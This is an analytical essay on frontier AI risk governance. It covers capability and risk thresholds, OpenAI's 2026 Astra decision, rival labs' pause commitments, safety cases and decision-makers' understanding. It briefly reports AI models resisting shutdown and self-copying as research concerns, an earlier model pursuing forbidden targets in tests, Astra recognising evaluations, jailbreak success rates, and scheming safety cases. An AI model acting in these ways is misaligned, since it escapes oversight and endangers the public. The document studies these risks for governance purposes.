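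### Capability thresholds

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three fields of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It looks for routes to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

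At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This is practical because an adviser who puts the risk at 0.12% and one who puts it at 20% can still agree that the model broke into a well-defended computer during a test.

Choosing where to set a threshold still requires a judgment about how likely harm is. If OpenAI requires its strictest safeguards only for a model that can attack "many" well-defended systems, it has judged that weaker safeguards are enough for a model that can attack a few. Someone more worried about the risk would set the threshold lower.

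Capability tests also have weaknesses. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting in Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting might get more out of it. A model may also be weak on the tested tasks but strong on a related task that is dangerous. And a score doesn't measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

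OpenAI tracks a worrying capability only if the company can measure it and describe a plausible route to harm. It puts others on a research list, including a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. This makes sense for designing tests, but it means the least understood dangers trigger the fewest automatic safeguards.

### Limits stated as risk

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. In US aviation, a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds and worked out how AI companies and regulators could use them, at a time when there was little other research on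 the subject.

The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 debate put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or about one in 64,000 a year if spread evenly. That is within the nuclear industry's upper limit but about 16 times its lower one, so even this estimate would not count as broadly acceptable for a power station. The worried group's estimate of 20% is about one in 350 a year, nearly 30 times the upper limit. The comparison is rough because the nuclear limits apply to a single plant, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone at once.

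Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating limits this way. A company that has named its limit in advance can't look at an estimate and then decide that this much risk is fine. It can compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. It can also replace a safeguard when a better one comes along.

The main disadvantage of risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, and a company could exploit this by producing a conveniently low figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide.

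The earlier invented example of cybercrime shows how this could work. In it, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. Suppose a regulator allows a new model to add at most another $10 million a year. The success rate can then rise to 4%. If experts think a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks would raise it that far, the developer sets its capability threshold at 60%. A stronger model that would raise the success rate to 5% would add $15 million a year, so the developer would need safeguards that block at least a third of that added damage.

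The developer can now decide by looking at a test score, but the uncertainty remains. If there are really 300 groups, a model exactly at the threshold adds $30 million a year, and nobody who sees only the score will notice. The threshold is therefore worth publishing with the estimates behind it, so that others can correct them.

Where the data allow it, Caputo and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards attached to each tier. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a minor harm or a 1% chance of a serious one might be acceptable, but a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might not. They think the records of past cyberattacks are good enough for this approach. They expect the error bars for loss of control to be too wide, so they suggest using written scenarios instead, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial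 versions as lower tiers.

This division of labour is sensible, though it reserves numbers for harms that people already understand fairly well. Caputo and colleagues also point out that no single company's limit can control the total risk to society, which comes from all companies together. If five companies each release four models a year, and each release carries an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, every release meets a limit of one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2% a year.

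### The Astra decision

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it might have a model at its Critical threshold. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in the coding and cyber skills of Astra, an unreleased model that became GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before the announcement that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities.

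A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI imposed stricter security requirements on Astra and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet them. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It gave two reasons, Astra's possible Critical rating and the July attack on Hugging Face, so the threshold alone does not explain the pause.

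The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and during that test Astra also found and used two that nobody had reported. In an expert assessment, it broke into a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system.

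In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Most users would get the model soon, but its most advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to other people doing defensive security work. Everyone else would face stricter refusals.

### What "cannot rule out" changes

Under an ordinary threshold, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to stop work on Astra would have had to show that it had reached Critical. But once OpenAI said it could not rule this out, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to continue. For the 25 days until the company reached a firm conclusion, they had to show that the work met the stricter requirements.

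This can be right even if the model probably isn't Critical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the time lost to stricter requirements counts as a loss of 1, and that working without them leads to an expected loss of 50 if the model is Critical. The requirements are then worth having if the probability that it is Critical exceeds 2%. At 30%, a company that waits for proof faces an expected loss of 15 to avoid a loss of 1. Adopting the requirements resembles maximin, because the developer acts as though the worse possibility were true, but here the precaution is a small burden and lasts only until better evidence arrives.

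Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model. Tests without a failure can't show that the failure rate is zero, and a model that fails a capability test may still have the capability. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, so it must have had some idea of how much evidence is enough to rule out Critical. The August announcement doesn't state that standard. Without it, a company could choose between "cannot rule out" and "no evidence of" depending on whether a delay is convenient.

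The wording of the threshold also leaves room for interpretation. The first definition of Critical requires attacks on "many" systems, and OpenAI's published examples concern a browser, the software that runs code inside browsers, and an operating system. A company in a hurry could have argued that these weren't many, but OpenAI chose the cautious reading.

OpenAI's August statements also don't make clear whether it kept an earlier promise. In the 2025 framework, it said that if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, some training and testing of Astra continued under the new requirements. Perhaps those requirements were the Critical standard, or perhaps the promise did not yet apply because OpenAI had not determined that Astra had reached Critical, only that it couldn't rule this out.

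OpenAI was much less explicit about doubt when discussing Astra's safeguards than when discussing its capabilities. It wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without saying what level of risk would be sufficient. In the results it published, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in which testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past Astra's own refusals. OpenAI has other safeguards behind those refusals, but the announcement has no figure for how often all of them would fail together.

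In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That is a real improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of runs, which the announcement leaves out. If Astra had 30 clean runs, for example, its true rate could still be about 10%. Astra also recognised about half the time that it was being tested, as Rodriguez reported. Anyone reading the announcement on 1 September had to take "sufficiently" on trust, though OpenAI promised more detail in the document published at launch.

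### Promises among rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Dario Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote in November that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are great. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also says he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and he rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed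 probability of disaster. If so, a careful developer has a reason to stay at the frontier.

The condition about a lead greatly weakens the policy. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic would almost never have to pause. If it is, Anthropic would have to estimate its lead just when a pause would hurt it most.

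Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" by adopting good practices that attract staff and customers, so that competitors copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this sometimes works, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which draws others into that race, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

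Anthropic paused pretraining in November, though no published commitment appears to have required it to. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish delay. Amodei doesn't name a test in the passage that would end the delay, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

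Amodei now wants a law that would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The law would resemble the promise that Anthropic dropped, but would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Neither the promise nor the proposal currently requires anyone to stop.

OpenAI faces the same pressure. Since April 2025, a clause has let it relax its requirements after a rival's release. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause covers even models with "critical risk", though OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". In late September the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and it later held back the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains. Its announcements about Astra don't rely on the April 2025 clause.

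These decisions show that competition doesn't always determine the outcome, but it still has an influence because each company has to guess what the others are doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Shared thresholds would reduce the guesswork if companies didn't move them later. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition increased, though that count depends on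 which revisions you consider a retreat.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI now uses safety cases for its frontier models. The company expects the new measures to slow its releases but make it more confident about them, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the policy from IT之家.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to order drugs. The top claim of the agent's safety case is that it will order a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 orders. The evidence is a trial of 30,000 orders without a dangerous dose, which by the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the rate of dangerous doses. The argument connecting this evidence to the claim is that the trial orders resemble the ones the agent will handle.

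A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Here, all the trial orders were for adults, and a child's dose depends on weight. The hospital can run another trial with children's orders, or narrow the claim by keeping the agent off the children's ward. If it does neither, the objection stays in the safety case as residual doubt, with the hospital's reasons for accepting it.

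A capability threshold gives a decision-maker a yes or no, while a safety case shows which part of the argument is weakest. But a safety case has no standard place to state the probability that the whole argument is wrong, which Ord and colleagues showed can matter more than the stated risk. The developer also usually writes the safety case and may leave out the most awkward defeaters, so an argument that looks neat may be incomplete.

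### Can decision-makers show what they understand?

Even an honest safety case doesn't help if the person who relies on it can't follow it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about two trends. Reviewers have less time, and AI systems increasingly write the documents, which can look coherent even when nobody understands them. In their proposal, decision-makers would have to show that they understand four things:

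- the argument that the system is safe
- the system itself and where people will use it
- the decision and what follows if it is wrong
- why this is the right decision to be taking, rather than some alternative

The last one matters because an executive might understand every detail of whether to release a model in March and never ask whether a limited trial would be better.

The proposal has two main documents. Specialists write the first, called the Understanding Basis, which adds some checks to an ordinary safety case. They ask whether the argument is coherent, whether evidence supports it, and whether it agrees with what people in other fields know. They also list the useful simplifications in the argument and ask whether each is true enough for this decision. For example, an engineer might treat human reviewers as independent of each other, which is never quite true but may be close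 enough for a low-risk product.

The decision-maker writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. For each of the four things, they must trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it could be revised. They may rely on a specialist for parts they can't follow, but they must say where, and why that person deserves their trust. If the documents make them uneasy for no clear reason, they record that too, and someone investigates.

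They also keep a list of what they don't understand, with a note of whether the decision depends on each item. An executive deciding on Astra's release might have written something like this invented example:

| Not fully understood | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| How the testers chose the 20 recent flaws | No, because the experts' separate work also found the capability | Record it |
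| How many runs lie behind "no attempts" | Yes | Ask before deciding |
| How hard real attackers will try | Yes | Give a small group access first |

This seems to be the most useful part of the proposal. The executive doesn't have to become an expert or state a probability, and the last row gives a reason for a limited release that anyone can check.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. The first took 12 weeks. Four people with different backgrounds played the specialists and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. The chief executive wanted to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model throughout the company. The team began with a real safety case in which DeepMind argued that the model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its users. They found objections to the safety case that they couldn't resolve.

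So the team first limited the model to writing code for RobotCorp's products. It then replaced the decision to deploy with a smaller one, whether to invest in better controls and collect evidence for a later decision. Comparing the argument with government guidance on malicious employees also showed that the team had not considered that an AI system might influence staff or help a dishonest employee.

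In the second trial, Barrett and colleagues sketched how the method would apply to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that superintelligence would kill us all. They had no particular system to describe, so they had to cover a whole category of systems and relied more on theory and indirect evidence than on measurements. They could still identify the less well-supported parts of the argument. They suggest that if people can't understand a very advanced AI system, that fact may itself be worth knowing when deciding about it.

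Nobody took the tests that would show whether a decision-maker understands the material. The RobotCorp team had too little evidence to check every claim or to work out how much doubt remained. The person who had developed the method supported the trial, and no second team spent 12 weeks on the same problem with an ordinary safety case. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from careful people having time to think. The most persuasive finding, though small, is that the team members discovered gaps in their own understanding when they wrote the personal statements, even though they had written the safety argument themselves.

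The list is also easy to abuse, because an executive who wants to launch can write "no" in the second column every time. Someone with no stake in the launch would have to check it, and such people have begun to work inside the companies. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are assessing models and safeguards at OpenAI. An assessor could ask the executive what happens if a "no" should have been "yes".

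### No agreed level of acceptable risk

None of these documents can establish how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, including setting criteria for acceptable risk, judging whether a risk meets them, and deciding whether to deploy. For some problems, researchers haven't reached a consensus. For others, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or companies fail to apply methods that people already agree on. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately leave the solutions to those involved.

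In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria first, then analyses the risk and compares the results with those criteria. A developer whose criterion is "sufficiently minimize" has nothing definite to compare its analysis with. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this complaint about OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in 2025, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". More testing can't fix that, because setting a definite criterion requires a decision about values.

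Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind any such level: how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. All three arose with Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes slow or block legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Suppose the safeguards prevent one attack a year that would have caused $200 million in damage, but also delay repairs, allowing three attacks that cause $50 million each. The safeguards then prevent a net $50 million in damage a year. If the delays allow five such attacks instead, the safeguards add a net $50 million in damage. There is no agreed method for making this comparison with real estimates, and Caputo and colleagues say that researchers first need to get much better at measuring the benefits.

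Regulators have mostly asked developers to follow a process without setting an acceptable level of risk. The EU AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models need a closer look. Under the Act, measures should also be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the European rules and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and it still bases its definition of the most serious risks on its own framework.

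Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears that risk. A regulator could start by requiring developers to state, for each release, how much risk they accepted and how sure they were. Even a range as wide as one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would let people argue about whether one in 1,000 is too high, which they can't do when a developer uses a word like "sufficiently" instead of a number.
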